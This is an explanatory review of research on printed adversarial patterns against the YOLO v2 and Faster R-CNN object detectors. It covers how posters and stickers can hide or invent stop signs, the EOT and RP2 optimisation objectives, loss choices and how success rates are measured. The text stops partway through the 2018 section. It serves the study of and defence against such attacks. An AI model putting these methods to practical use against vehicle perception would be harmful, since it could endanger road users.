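# Physical adversarial examples against object detectors: hiding and inventing stop signs for YOLO and Faster R-CNN

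## How object detectors work and what a printed attack must achieve

A physical adversarial example is a real object altered, usually with a printed pattern, so that a computer vision model gives a wrong answer when a camera films it. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use detectors to find signs, pedestrians and other vehicles, so these attacks matter for road safety. The best-studied case is the stop sign. Researchers have printed posters and stickers that make a detector miss a real stop sign or report one where there is none. In 2017 researchers still disagreed about whether a printed sign could fool a detector. They have since moved their experiments from office walls to commercial cars.

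Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the pixel adjustments that most increased the network's error, and the same change also fooled a second network trained on different images. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) give the usual formal definition of such an attack in *ShapeShifter*. Given a model C and an input x that C labels correctly, an untargeted attack looks for an input x′ within a small distance ε of x such that C(x′) ≠ C(x). A targeted attack also requires C(x′) to equal a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance.

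In a printed attack, the attacker can alter only the object in front of the camera, not the pixels that reach the model. A change too faint for people to see is also likely to be lost in the printer or the lens, so physical attacks use visible patterns. Instead of a strict limit on the size of the change, they require only that a person still recognise the stop sign or mistake the pattern for graffiti or fading.

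### Classifiers and detectors

Most early attacks, digital and physical, aimed at classifiers. A classifier takes one image and returns one label, on the assumption that the image shows one main object. The road-sign classifiers that researchers attacked in 2017 worked on close crops of a sign, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector takes the whole street scene and must determine how many objects it contains, where they are and what each one is. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that an attack on a sign classifier is of little practical interest because models outside the laboratory don't receive signs that are already cropped.

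A detector has to place its boxes, so it needs a measure of how well a box fits. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a stop sign fills a box 90 pixels wide, and the predicted box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 60 pixels of width and cover 120 between them, so the IoU is 0.5. A common test rule counts that as a correct detection, although the box is off by a third of the sign's width. Lu and colleagues stress that even strong detectors place their boxes loosely, which matters for making a printed pattern that works.

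### YOLO v2

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO family of detectors. A single network processes the full image once and outputs all boxes and labels together, which makes it fast enough for live video. The second version, introduced in *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016), became a main target of the early stop-sign experiments. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

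The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so an input of 608 by 608 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 19, or 361 cells. The network predicts five boxes for each cell, starting from five template shapes. Redmon and Farhadi obtained these templates by grouping the box shapes in the training images, and chose five as a compromise between finding more objects and keeping the model simple. For each box, the network outputs two values that place the box's centre inside its cell, two that stretch or shrink the template, and one that gives the box confidence. Stretching the template can make a box much larger than its cell. The network also outputs 80 class probabilities for each box, one for each category in MS-COCO, a public image collection of everyday objects that includes stop signs.

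That makes 85 numbers per box and 425 per cell. The full output is 19 × 19 × 425 numbers, which describe 361 × 5 = 1,805 candidate boxes per video frame.

Nearly all of the candidates are worthless, and two filters remove them. The first filter uses box confidence and class probability. Box confidence estimates the probability that the box holds some object, multiplied by the IoU between the box and that object, so a badly placed box should score low even when it contains something. Class probability estimates how likely the object is to be, for example, a stop sign, given that the box contains an object. The detector multiplies the two and discards any box whose product falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a box with confidence 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.54 and stays. If the confidence drops to 0.1, the score is 0.09 and the detector discards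 the box, even though the stop-sign probability is still 0.9.

The second filter, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicate boxes. A large sign, or one on the border between cells, can produce good boxes from several cells. The filter keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. Some newer versions of YOLO do without this filter. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the version of that name, lists YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26 as models trained to output a single box per object.

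### Faster R-CNN

The other standard target, *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), detects objects in two stages. A region proposal network first marks areas that might contain an object of any kind, and a second network then classifies the contents of each area. Both stages use the same feature map, a grid of numbers that earlier layers compute from the image, so the proposals add little computing time.

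The region proposal network slides a small window over this map. At each position it evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 60 × 40 × 9, or about 20,000, anchors. The network gives each anchor an objectness score, which separates objects of any class from background, and a correction to its position and size. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with a true box is above 0.7, or is higher than any other anchor's IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every true box is below 0.3, and training ignores the remaining anchors. Non-maximum suppression at an IoU of 0.7 then cuts the proposals to about 2,000, and in normal use the top 300 go to the next stage.

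The second stage comes from an earlier detector, which Girshick (2015) described in *Fast R-CNN*. Proposals vary in size, but the layers that label them need a fixed-size input. The detector therefore lays a grid, for example of 7 by 7 cells, over each proposal and keeps only the largest feature value in each cell. From these values, the network computes a probability for each object class and for a catch-all "background" class, along with a refined box for each object class. A final round of non-maximum suppression, run separately for each class, removes duplicates.

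The proposals overlap heavily, so the detector can do without many of them. When Ren and colleagues cut the number of proposals from 300 to 100, mean average precision, the usual combined score for labelling and box placement, fell only from 56.8% to 55.1%. This experiment tested ordinary accuracy rather than attacks, but it gives some idea of how many regions a detector can lose before it begins to miss objects.

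### Hiding an object and inventing one

The two basic attacks place opposite demands on the attacker. A disappearance attack makes the detector miss a real object, while a creation attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) calls the first a hiding attack and the second an appearing attack.

To hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 in a given frame, the attacker has to bring the stop-sign score of all 1,805 boxes below the threshold. Most boxes lie on sky or tarmac and are already below it, so the difficulty is in suppressing the boxes around the sign. If twelve of them report the sign, a pattern that suppresses only the eleven highest-scoring boxes fails, because the twelfth, which non-maximum suppression would otherwise have deleted as a duplicate, becomes the detection. The attacker can lower each box's score by reducing either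 of its factors, the confidence that an object is present or the probability that it is a stop sign. Faster R-CNN poses a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that many proposals of different sizes and shapes cover a single object, and the attack must mislead the classification in all of them. The attack could also work earlier, by preventing the proposals from forming.

To create a sign, an attack needs only one box, but that box's confidence and stop-sign probability must both be high. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) used a threshold of 0.1 for the product of the two, so a confidence above 0.2 and a probability above 50% were enough. The sticker also has to supply all the evidence for a sign on a wall that has none, at whatever size and position it appears in the frame, so creation is harder than these numbers suggest.

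Mislabelling falls between hiding a sign and inventing one. The detector still draws a box around the sign but gives it the wrong label. Chen and colleagues tried to make the detector label stop signs as "person" or "sports ball". A car that relies on the label "stop sign" would miss the sign in either case, although it might well brake for a person.

Attackers deliver these patterns in two forms. A poster attack covers or replaces the whole face of the sign with a full-size print. A sticker attack uses prints that cover only part of an object or are placed alone on another surface. A poster gives the attacker more area to work with, while stickers on a real sign leave much of its red colour and white lettering visible, which the detector can still use.

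A lower threshold makes signs harder to hide and easier to invent, and published tests use widely different thresholds. Eykholt and colleagues used 10% for YOLO v2 and gave its default as 25%. The Faster R-CNN program in the same paper had a default of 80%. Chen and colleagues attacked another copy of Faster R-CNN and lowered its threshold from the default 50% to 30% to make their test harder. A stop sign that scores 60% counts as hidden at the 80% threshold and as detected at all the others, so success rates are hard to compare unless the thresholds are known.

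### What a printed pattern must survive

A printed attack has to work on every image that a moving camera takes of it, while a digital attack has to work on only one. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) set out the conditions for road signs. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how to evaluate printed patches, gives a similar list: viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artifacts and sensing noise.

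A printed attack has to work at changing distances as a car approaches. A sign 30 metres away appears a third as wide as it does at 10 metres and fills about a ninth as many pixels, so the camera loses the pattern's fine detail first. In 2018 experiments, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that at long range, in poor light or at sharp angles, the camera picked up the sign's shape, general colour and lettering but not the pattern, so the attack failed. Later measurements with other printed patterns also suggest that attacks weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test of 30 types of patch, filmed with a phone in varying light, in which detection accuracy rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres.

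From an angle, the pattern appears narrower and the camera records less of it. Attacks are generally strongest head-on and weaken unevenly towards the sides. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found some effect even at extreme angles but otherwise erratic results, which it attributed partly to ambient light and losses in the imaging process. Sun, shade and weather change the colours that reach the lens, and dirt on the lens or sign can cover part of the pattern.

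A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours, and it shifts some of those, so the printed pattern never quite matches the one the computer calculated. Attack algorithms therefore tend to penalise colours that a printer cannot make. The camera sensor also adds noise, so the pattern cannot be too faint.

A printed attack on a detector, unlike one on a classifier, must work wherever the sign appears in the frame. As the car moves, the centre of the sign passes from one YOLO grid cell to the next, and different candidate boxes become responsible for detecting it. The first patterns that Eykholt and colleagues computed for YOLO v2 stopped working as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. The boxes are also placed loosely around the sign, so the pattern may sit left of centre in one box and low in another. Lu and colleagues note that YOLO also uses pixels outside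 a box to decide what is in it. Those surroundings change as well, and an attacker who sticks a print on the sign can't control them.

The standard method for handling all these conditions is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many simulated views.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines this as including the training data, architecture and training settings, but in practice an attacker mainly needs the architecture and weights, which are enough to compute how each change of colour in the pattern would move each score. Few people outside a carmaker have that access to the detector in its cars. Researchers still study the white-box case to find the worst an attacker could do. Eykholt and colleagues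 also argued in 2017 that a determined attacker could get close to white-box access by reverse-engineering the vehicle.

A transfer attack needs no such access. The attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model that they can inspect freely and hopes it also fools the real target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial images can transfer between networks, but transfer is harder for a pattern that must also survive printing and keep working as a car drives past the sign. NIST also describes attacks that send a model many test images and learn from its outputs. These are better suited to an online service that returns scores than to a detector sealed inside a car.

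In most of this research, experimenters film an approach to the sign, run the detector on the video and measure success as a share of frames. For a disappearance attack, the frame-level success rate is the percentage of frames in which the detector reports no stop sign. If a ten-second approach yields 300 frames and the detector misses the sign in 240, the rate is 80%.

That number does not distinguish between 60 frames with a correct detection scattered over the whole approach and 60 that all fall in the last two seconds, a difference that matters to a driver. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a real system would generally base decisions on a majority of predictions rather than a few frames, and that their tests covered only the detector.

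A frame-level rate also needs a clean control, the same test with an unmodified sign. Detectors miss ordinary signs too, especially small and distant ones. Lu and colleagues found that as signs get smaller in the frame, YOLO stops detecting them well before Faster R-CNN does. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) made this baseline central to its proposed score for physical attacks. If, in the example above, the detector also misses a plain stop sign in 90 of the 300 frames, the pattern accounts for only about 150 of the 240 misses, and the reported 80% miss rate reflects an effect of 50 percentage points.

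## 2017: the dispute over whether a printed sign could fool a detector

Lu, Sibai and colleagues opened the dispute in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and found that a classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them. But they took one close-up photo of each image, while a car's camera sees a sign from a new distance and angle in every frame. Lu and colleagues suspected that an adversarial pattern would work only within a narrow range of distances, so a car that took a running majority vote over its frames would still recognise the sign.

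To test this, the researchers took 180 photos of stop signs from a car. They cropped the signs from 100 of the photos and used three existing attack methods to compute altered versions meant to fool YOLO. One method takes a single large step in the direction that most increases the model's error, one takes twenty smaller steps, and one (L-BFGS) searches for the smallest possible change. The researchers printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were much smaller than road signs, so these distances represented several metres on a road.

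| Printed sign | YOLO detects it at 0.5 m | YOLO detects it at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65% | 28% |
| Single large step | 57% | 29% |
| Twenty smaller steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS search | 34% | 33% |

YOLO detected the altered signs as often as the plain ones at 1.5 metres, and Lu and colleagues concluded that distance destroys the attack. The results only partly support this conclusion, because YOLO detected barely a quarter of the plain signs at that distance, leaving little room for an attack to reduce detection. At half a metre, the twenty-step method cut detection by more than half, so the experiment already included a printed attack that worked on a detector, though only at one distance.

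Greater distance sometimes made the attack more effective. The team also computed patterns on a road-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. Patterns made with the single-step method reduced detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. These patterns were coarser, so the researchers thought a camera could pick them up better from further away.

For a road test, the team attached prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with YOLO running on two frames per second. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and correctly in the rest. Otherwise its results for altered and plain prints were similar, though the team gave no frame counts. They also admitted that their attack on YOLO was poorly aimed. It pushed the network's whole output towards zero, including box positions and the scores of unrelated classes,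 so much of the optimisation was irrelevant to hiding stop signs.

They ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Optimising over many views

Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post of 17 July for the AI company OpenAI. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labelled one altered photo of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the photo by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye attributed this fragility to optimising the image for a single view. When he optimised it over many random sizes, rotations and shifts, the classifier gave the wrong label under all of them.

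Athalye and Ilya Sutskever wrote up the method, expectation over transformation, that same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, later extended it to solid objects. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and y the wrong label the attacker wants. Let t be one viewing condition, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range T. EOT looks for the x′ that maximises

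E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E is the average over conditions drawn from T. The first term rewards a high probability of the wrong label. The second penalizes visible change, where d measures how different the altered and original images look under the same condition and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose there are only three conditions: near, middle and far. Pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 near, 0.90 in the middle and 0.01 far away. Pattern B gives it 0.60 in all three. A has the slightly higher average probability, 0.63 to 0.60. But EOT averages the natural logarithms, which are −0.01, −0.11 and −4.61 for A, an average of −1.57, and −0.51 throughout for B. EOT therefore selects B, which fools the model in every view, over A, which fails in one. If B also needs a more visible change, with a penalty of 0.5 against 0.2 for A, the totals are −1.01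 for B and −1.77 for A, so EOT still selects B.

Because the range of conditions is endless, the algorithm draws a random batch of them at each step, computes how every pixel should change under each one, and adjusts the pixels in the average direction of those changes.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photos this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of the transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos from many viewpoints and "turtle" in two. The classifier always labelled an unaltered print of the same turtle correctly. The attack needed larger changes to work across a wider range of conditions.

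This settled the July question for classifiers, but not for detectors, which have to find the object first.

### Road signs cropped for a classifier

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) tested their attack on real stop signs. They computed their patterns with Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which also averages over many views but uses photographs of the sign and changes only its surface. They attacked two classifiers that took images of 32 by 32 pixels. One sorted American signs into 17 types, and the other was trained on German signs with American stop signs added.

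The team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack succeeded if the classifier for American signs labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". A poster that looked like a faded stop sign and a set of black and white rectangular stickers each succeeded in all 15 photos. Stickers that spelled out "LOVE HATE" succeeded in 10. The team then filmed the signs from a car at up to 20 miles per hour and tested every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 37 of 37 frames and the rectangles in 28 of 33. On the other classifier, where the target label was "Speed Limit 80", rectangular stickers succeeded in 12 of 15 photos and 28 of 32 frames. The American-sign classifier correctly labelled every frame of an unmodified sign filmed in the same way, so ordinary error can't explain most of these results.

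The researchers had, however, cropped every one of these images to the sign beforehand.

### The same signs in front of YOLO and Faster R-CNN

In October, Lu and colleagues tested this material on standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN that had not been trained on adversarial signs. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs printed in Evtimov and colleagues' paper. In the drive-by videos, both detected the signs with posters and stickers about as well as the unmodified ones. Evtimov's group then supplied the videos at full resolution, and on these YOLO did better still and Faster R-CNN detected even small, distant signs.

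Lu and colleagues published the videos with the boxes drawn in but gave no frame counts, because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test. That is fair for their main claim, but it leaves open whether the patterns made the detectors miss the sign in a few frames. The experiment was also limited because Evtimov and colleagues had computed the patterns to fool small classifiers, not detectors. The October result shows that those patterns did not carry over to detectors, but it could not show that a pattern computed against a detector would fail. Lu and colleagues did not claim that such a pattern would fail, only that nobody had yet produced one.

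They did offer four reasons to expect difficulty.

Cropping accurately to a sign and resizing the crop removes most of the effect of distance. A sign 90 pixels wide and one 30 pixels wide are both resized to 32 pixels before classification, so they differ only in lost detail. Tilting the sign also has less effect, because resizing stretches the narrowed image back out. This is a sound objection to treating the classifier results as evidence about detectors, although cropping did not remove every effect of angle. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that their stickers came out too narrow in resized images taken from the side, so they enlarged the stickers to compensate.

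Lu and colleagues found it puzzling that a network would make the same mistake across a range of distances and angles, and thought cropping was the simpler explanation. The work on EOT already counted against this. Athalye's classifier kept making the same mistake when the image was randomly resized and rotated, with no cropping to undo those changes, because the optimiser had searched for an image that produced that mistake across many sizes and rotations.

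A low-resolution crop of 32 by 32 pixels has only 1,024 pixels, nearly all of them on the sign, so an attacker might need to alter few of them. Lu and colleagues contrasted this with YOLO, where they said each prediction uses at least 64 by 64 pixels. But that figure comes from the original YOLO, which divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. In YOLO v2 a cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, although the network also uses a much wider area around it. Attacks can also work at higher resolution, since Athalye and colleagues fooled Inception v3, a classifier that normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels.

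A detector's loose placement of boxes could also disrupt a pattern. Xie, Wang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in March 2017, when they altered digital photos to defeat Faster R-CNN (*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*). At first they attacked only the 300 or so regions that the detector proposed for the original photo, but the altered photo produced new proposals, which the detector could still label correctly. So they loosened the filter that removes overlapping proposals and attacked about 3,000 at once. The mean average precision of one version of the detector fell from 72% to 3%.

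Box shift was therefore a real obstacle, but an attacker could account for it in the optimisation. Xie and colleagues controlled every pixel of the image, which is far easier than controlling only a sign. In December 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that attacking a detector with printed patterns required simulating more conditions than attacking a classifier.

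A detector's input normally includes the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes. The July experiment had already given some evidence that the surroundings matter. YOLO found the stop sign in 30% of the original photos but in only 11% after the team had cropped them tightly. However, the surroundings can also make a sign harder to find, as the next experiment showed by accident.

### A pattern computed on the detector itself

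Two months later the Illinois group reversed its position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) computed patterns directly against Faster R-CNN and then tried them on YOLO. They called these the first adversarial examples to fool a detector, which was wrong for digital images because Xie and colleagues had done it nine months earlier. The new result was a pattern that could be printed and put on a sign, and that kept working throughout an approach to the sign.

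They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five varied frames from each. Twelve videos served to compute the pattern, five to decide when to stop, and five to test it. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand. From the corners they could calculate how a flat pattern would appear on the sign in that frame, and they adjusted its brightness to match. The quantity to minimise was the average over the N training frames:

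Φ(T) = (1/N) · [ s₁(T) + s₂(T) + … + s_N(T) ]

Here T is the pattern and sᵢ(T) is the stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gives in frame i with the pattern on the sign. In the published formula, sᵢ is the score of the strongest stop-sign box in the frame, though the team found that averaging over all the stop-sign boxes worked slightly better. The idea is the same as in EOT, but with filmed views instead of simulated ones. Because the detector produces its own boxes in each frame, the calculation also accounts for box shift.

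The optimiser has to find out which way to change each pixel. It computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on Φ, maps it from each frame back to the flat sign, and averages over the frames. Lu and colleagues found that using the gradient at its full size made the search stall, so they kept only its sign:

T(new) = T(old) − ε · sign(∇Φ)

The step ε is one brightness level on a scale of 256. If the gradient is 0.004 at one pixel and −0.0001 at another, the first pixel becomes one level darker and the second one level brighter, regardless of the gradients' sizes. Producing a pattern took hundreds or thousands of these steps. The team suggested that larger steps fail because mapping between a small sign in a frame and the full-size pattern loses information, and because the gradient of a deep network changes so quickly that it is reliable only over short distances.

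They produced three patterns, Stop 1, Stop 2 and Stop 3. Only the searches for Stop 2 and Stop 3 penalized patterns for looking unlike a normal sign. The searches for Stop 1 and Stop 2 ended once the pattern fooled Faster R-CNN in 90% of the validation frames. The search for Stop 3 ran for a large fixed number of steps and ended in a much more extreme pattern.

On the 25 digital test frames, Faster R-CNN never detected Stop 1 and detected Stop 2 once, though it had detected the unmodified sign in all 110 frames of the full set. YOLO detected the two patterns in 45 of 50 tests. Lu and colleagues wrote that their digital examples fool YOLO about half the time, but that rate matches only the frames with trees behind the sign. Across the training, validation and test frames, YOLO detected the patterns in 41 of 90 cases with trees behind the sign and in 117 of 130 with sky behind it. They did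 not report how often YOLO detected the unmodified sign in these frames, so some of the misses may not be due to the patterns.

### Large changes, stickers and smoothing

Lu and colleagues needed only a tiny change to hide a sign in a single image, but they had to distort the sign heavily to hide it across many views. Penalising the distortion changed how the pattern looked but did not make the distortion small. They found the same with a face detector built on Faster R-CNN. A small change hid the face in all 60 training frames, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 test frames because the change had fitted the particular training views. With a large change, the detector found the face in only one of the 20.

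Lu and colleagues inferred that the box-prediction step gives a detector some natural protection, but their own results suggest that the variety of views matters more. A tiny change fooled the same detector, with the same box-prediction step, when the change had to work for only one view. Athalye and colleagues also needed larger changes for wider ranges of views, even though their model predicted no boxes.

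The Illinois group tried to confine the pattern to one region of the sign, as a sticker would. Even with a very long search and extreme colours, the detector kept finding the sign at middle and near range. The attack worked only some of the time on distant signs, even in digital tests, where no printer or camera could weaken it. It never worked on faces. These results were evidence against sticker attacks, but only those this method could find. The note by Eykholt and colleagues, from the same month, described stickers that did hide a stop sign from YOLO.

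Simple image processing had recently worked well against adversarial examples for classifiers, so the group also tested two defences fast enough to run on live video. One halves the resolution of the image and then enlarges it. The other, total variation smoothing, removes fine detail and keeps the broad shapes. With either defence, Faster R-CNN went from finding none of ten signs altered by tiny single-image changes to finding all ten. The defences had almost no effect on the patterns made for many views. With Stop 1, detections rose from 1 to 8 out of 110 frames under either defence. On printed signs, neither defence changed the count for any pattern by more than seven frames out of roughly 200. Lu and colleagues suggested that a tiny change works by adding up many small numerical effects, which smoothing disrupts, while a large pattern works as a shape that the network recognises and that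 smoothing preserves.

### Printed signs and clean controls

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed each pattern in a darker and a brighter version, stuck the prints to a real 30-inch sign and filmed them from a passing car, with a plain stop sign nearby. They reported detections separately for tree and sky backgrounds and for three distances, so the altered and plain signs can be compared under similar conditions. The table below shows the share of frames in which Faster R-CNN detected each sign, with the three distances combined. The row for Stop 2 against trees omits the darker print because it had no plain sign for comparison.

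| Pattern and background | Altered sign detected | Plain sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stop 1, trees | 58 of 81 (72%) | 80 of 81 (99%) |
| Stop 2, trees | 16 of 37 (43%) | 34 of 37 (92%) |
| Stop 3, trees | 13 of 77 (17%) | 71 of 77 (92%) |
| Stop 1, sky | 62 of 104 (60%) | 29 of 106 (27%) |
| Stop 2, sky | 60 of 122 (49%) | 43 of 122 (35%) |
| Stop 3, sky | 65 of 132 (49%) | 80 of 128 (63%) |

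Against trees, all three patterns made the sign harder to detect, and Stop 3 had a very large effect. Against the sky, the detector found Stop 1 and Stop 2 more often than the plain sign.

An attack's success rate can be misleading without a clean control. In distant frames with sky behind the sign, Faster R-CNN detected Stop 1 and Stop 2 in only 7 of 93, which would give a disappearance attack a 92% success rate. But it detected the plain stop sign in only 2 of 93, a 98% "success" rate by the same measure, so the patterns hid nothing that the detector would otherwise have seen.

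This control was also flawed, because the plain sign was 20 inches across and the altered ones were 30. At the same distance, the plain sign filled less than half as many pixels. The difference in size probably explains much of the odd result at middle distance against the sky, where Faster R-CNN found Stop 1 and Stop 2 in 34 of 48 frames and the plain sign in 2 of 50. A plain sign of equal size would have been easier to detect, so the comparison tends to understate the patterns' effect. The result against trees is therefore more convincing, because the detector found the smaller plain sign in 92% of frames but missed the larger sign with Stop 3 in 83%.

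Even Stop 3 did not reliably hide a sign at every distance. At the nearest distance, Faster R-CNN detected it in 8 of 18 frames against trees and in 48 of 51 against the sky. YOLO detected the printed Stop 3 in 105 of 209 frames, but Lu and colleagues published no YOLO counts for the plain sign, so we can't tell how many of the 104 misses the pattern caused.

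## 2018: posters and stickers that hide a stop sign from YOLO v2

While the Illinois group worked on Faster R-CNN, Eykholt and colleagues, who had already fooled sign classifiers with stickers, turned to YOLO v2. In a short note of December 2017, they reported that two coloured rectangles on a real stop sign could hide it from the detector. They demonstrated this on several photos and a short video, running YOLO v2 at its default threshold of 25%. In the video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. They gave no success rates and left the algorithm for a later paper.

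At the end of the month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, put that distance at about 3 to 4 feet. They wrote that a self-driving car would not see such a sign, "possibly leading to a crash at an intersection".

In October, Lu and colleagues had thought that any pattern that fooled a detector would more likely work occasionally, when the view happened to be right, than throughout an approach. One video was not enough to tell which kind of pattern the stickers were. Eykholt and colleagues provided the algorithm and the frame counts in August 2018, when they presented their full paper at WOOT, a workshop on offensive security research. They also ran their videos through Faster R-CNN and tried to cause detections of signs that were not there, but most of the paper is about the disappearance attack on YOLO v2.

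### The RP2 objective

The attack extends RP2, the algorithm the group had built for sign classifiers. RP2 treats the design of a pattern as a minimisation problem. It adjusts δ, the change in colour at each point of the sign, to make the following sum as small as possible:

λ · ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* ) ]

M is the mask, a grid with a 1 wherever the pattern may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes all changes outside the permitted area. For a poster, the mask covers the whole octagon. For the stickers, it covers two horizontal bars, one near the top and one near the bottom. In the work on classifiers, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected how well an attack worked, and inferred that a network relies on some parts of a sign more than others.

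The p-norm ‖M·δ‖ₚ measures the total size of the change. With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. A pattern that changes three pixels by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 has a 1-norm of 0.5 and a 2-norm of 0.3. A larger weight λ penalizes the change more heavily, which gives a fainter pattern and usually a weaker attack. When the group raised λ to keep the changes to a right-turn sign subtle, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 11 of 15 views, compared with all 15 for the stop-sign poster. The different sign may also have contributed to the lower success rate.

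NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The group took it from earlier work on fooling face recognition with printed spectacle frames. It compares each colour p̂ in the pattern with every colour p′ on a list of printable ones:

NPS = Σ over p̂ of [ Π over p′ of |p̂ − p′| ]

For each pattern colour, the formula multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern colours. Suppose a printer could make only two greys, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8. A pattern colour of 0.2 scores 0 × 0.6 = 0, so it incurs no penalty. A mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and white, at 1.0, scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Because the distances are multiplied, one exact match brings a colour's score to zero, however far it is from the other printable colours.

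The last term measures whether the attack works. J is the loss, which is small when the model's output f is close to the attacker's goal y*, here a wrong label such as "Speed Limit 45". E averages the loss over many views xᵢ of the sign. For the classifiers, the views were photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, with further variations added by software. The alignment function Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign's geometry in view i. If the sign leans by ten degrees in a photo, Tᵢ turns the pattern by ten degrees too. The averaging is the same as in EOT, but the researchers included real photographs because they thought simulated views alone could miss subtle physical effects.

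For detectors, Eykholt and colleagues replaced the loss, simulated more of the views and measured the size of the pattern differently.

### A loss based on the highest score

For a classifier, J compares a single list of probabilities with the label the attacker wants. YOLO v2 produces such a list for every candidate box, and none of them may report a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues therefore used this loss:

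J_d = max over all cells s and boxes b of P(s, b, stop sign)

P is the stop-sign probability of one box, so the loss is the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the frame. The symbol y* now stands for the label the attacker wants to suppress.

Suppose three boxes overlap a sign, with scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.07, and the detection threshold is 0.1. The loss is the highest score, 0.62, and the algorithm changes the pattern to lower it. Once that score has fallen to 0.45, the loss is the second box's score, 0.48, so the algorithm lowers that next. The loss drops below 0.1 only when all three scores are below 0.1, which is also when the detector misses the sign.

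An average over the boxes would not guarantee this. Suppose pattern A leaves the three scores at 0.04, 0.04 and 0.13, and pattern B leaves all three at 0.09. A has the lower average (0.07 versus 0.09), but the detector still reports the sign because one box scores 0.13. B has the lower maximum and hides the sign.

Using the maximum also has a drawback, because only the highest-scoring box in each view determines the next change, and the scores of the other boxes can rise in the meantime. This may be why Lu, Sibai and Fabry got slightly better results on Faster R-CNN when they averaged over all the stop-sign boxes.

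Eykholt and colleagues describe P as the probability of the class, whereas YOLO applies its threshold to the product of class probability and box confidence. The difference is harmless for hiding a sign, since confidence cannot exceed 1 and a class probability below 0.1 therefore guarantees a product below 0.1. But a loss that lowers only the stop-sign probability does not prevent a confident box from taking another label. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, a one-page summary of the group's work, mentions a video in which YOLO detects an umbrella instead of the stop sign. The group's frame counts treat every frame without a stop-sign box as a success, so YOLO may have detected some of the "disappeared" signs as other objects.

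### Random positions and rotations

The early patterns for YOLO failed when the sign moved, so the group placed the sign at a random position and rotated it by a random angle in each round of the optimisation. A pattern then had to work in many positions to achieve a low average loss.

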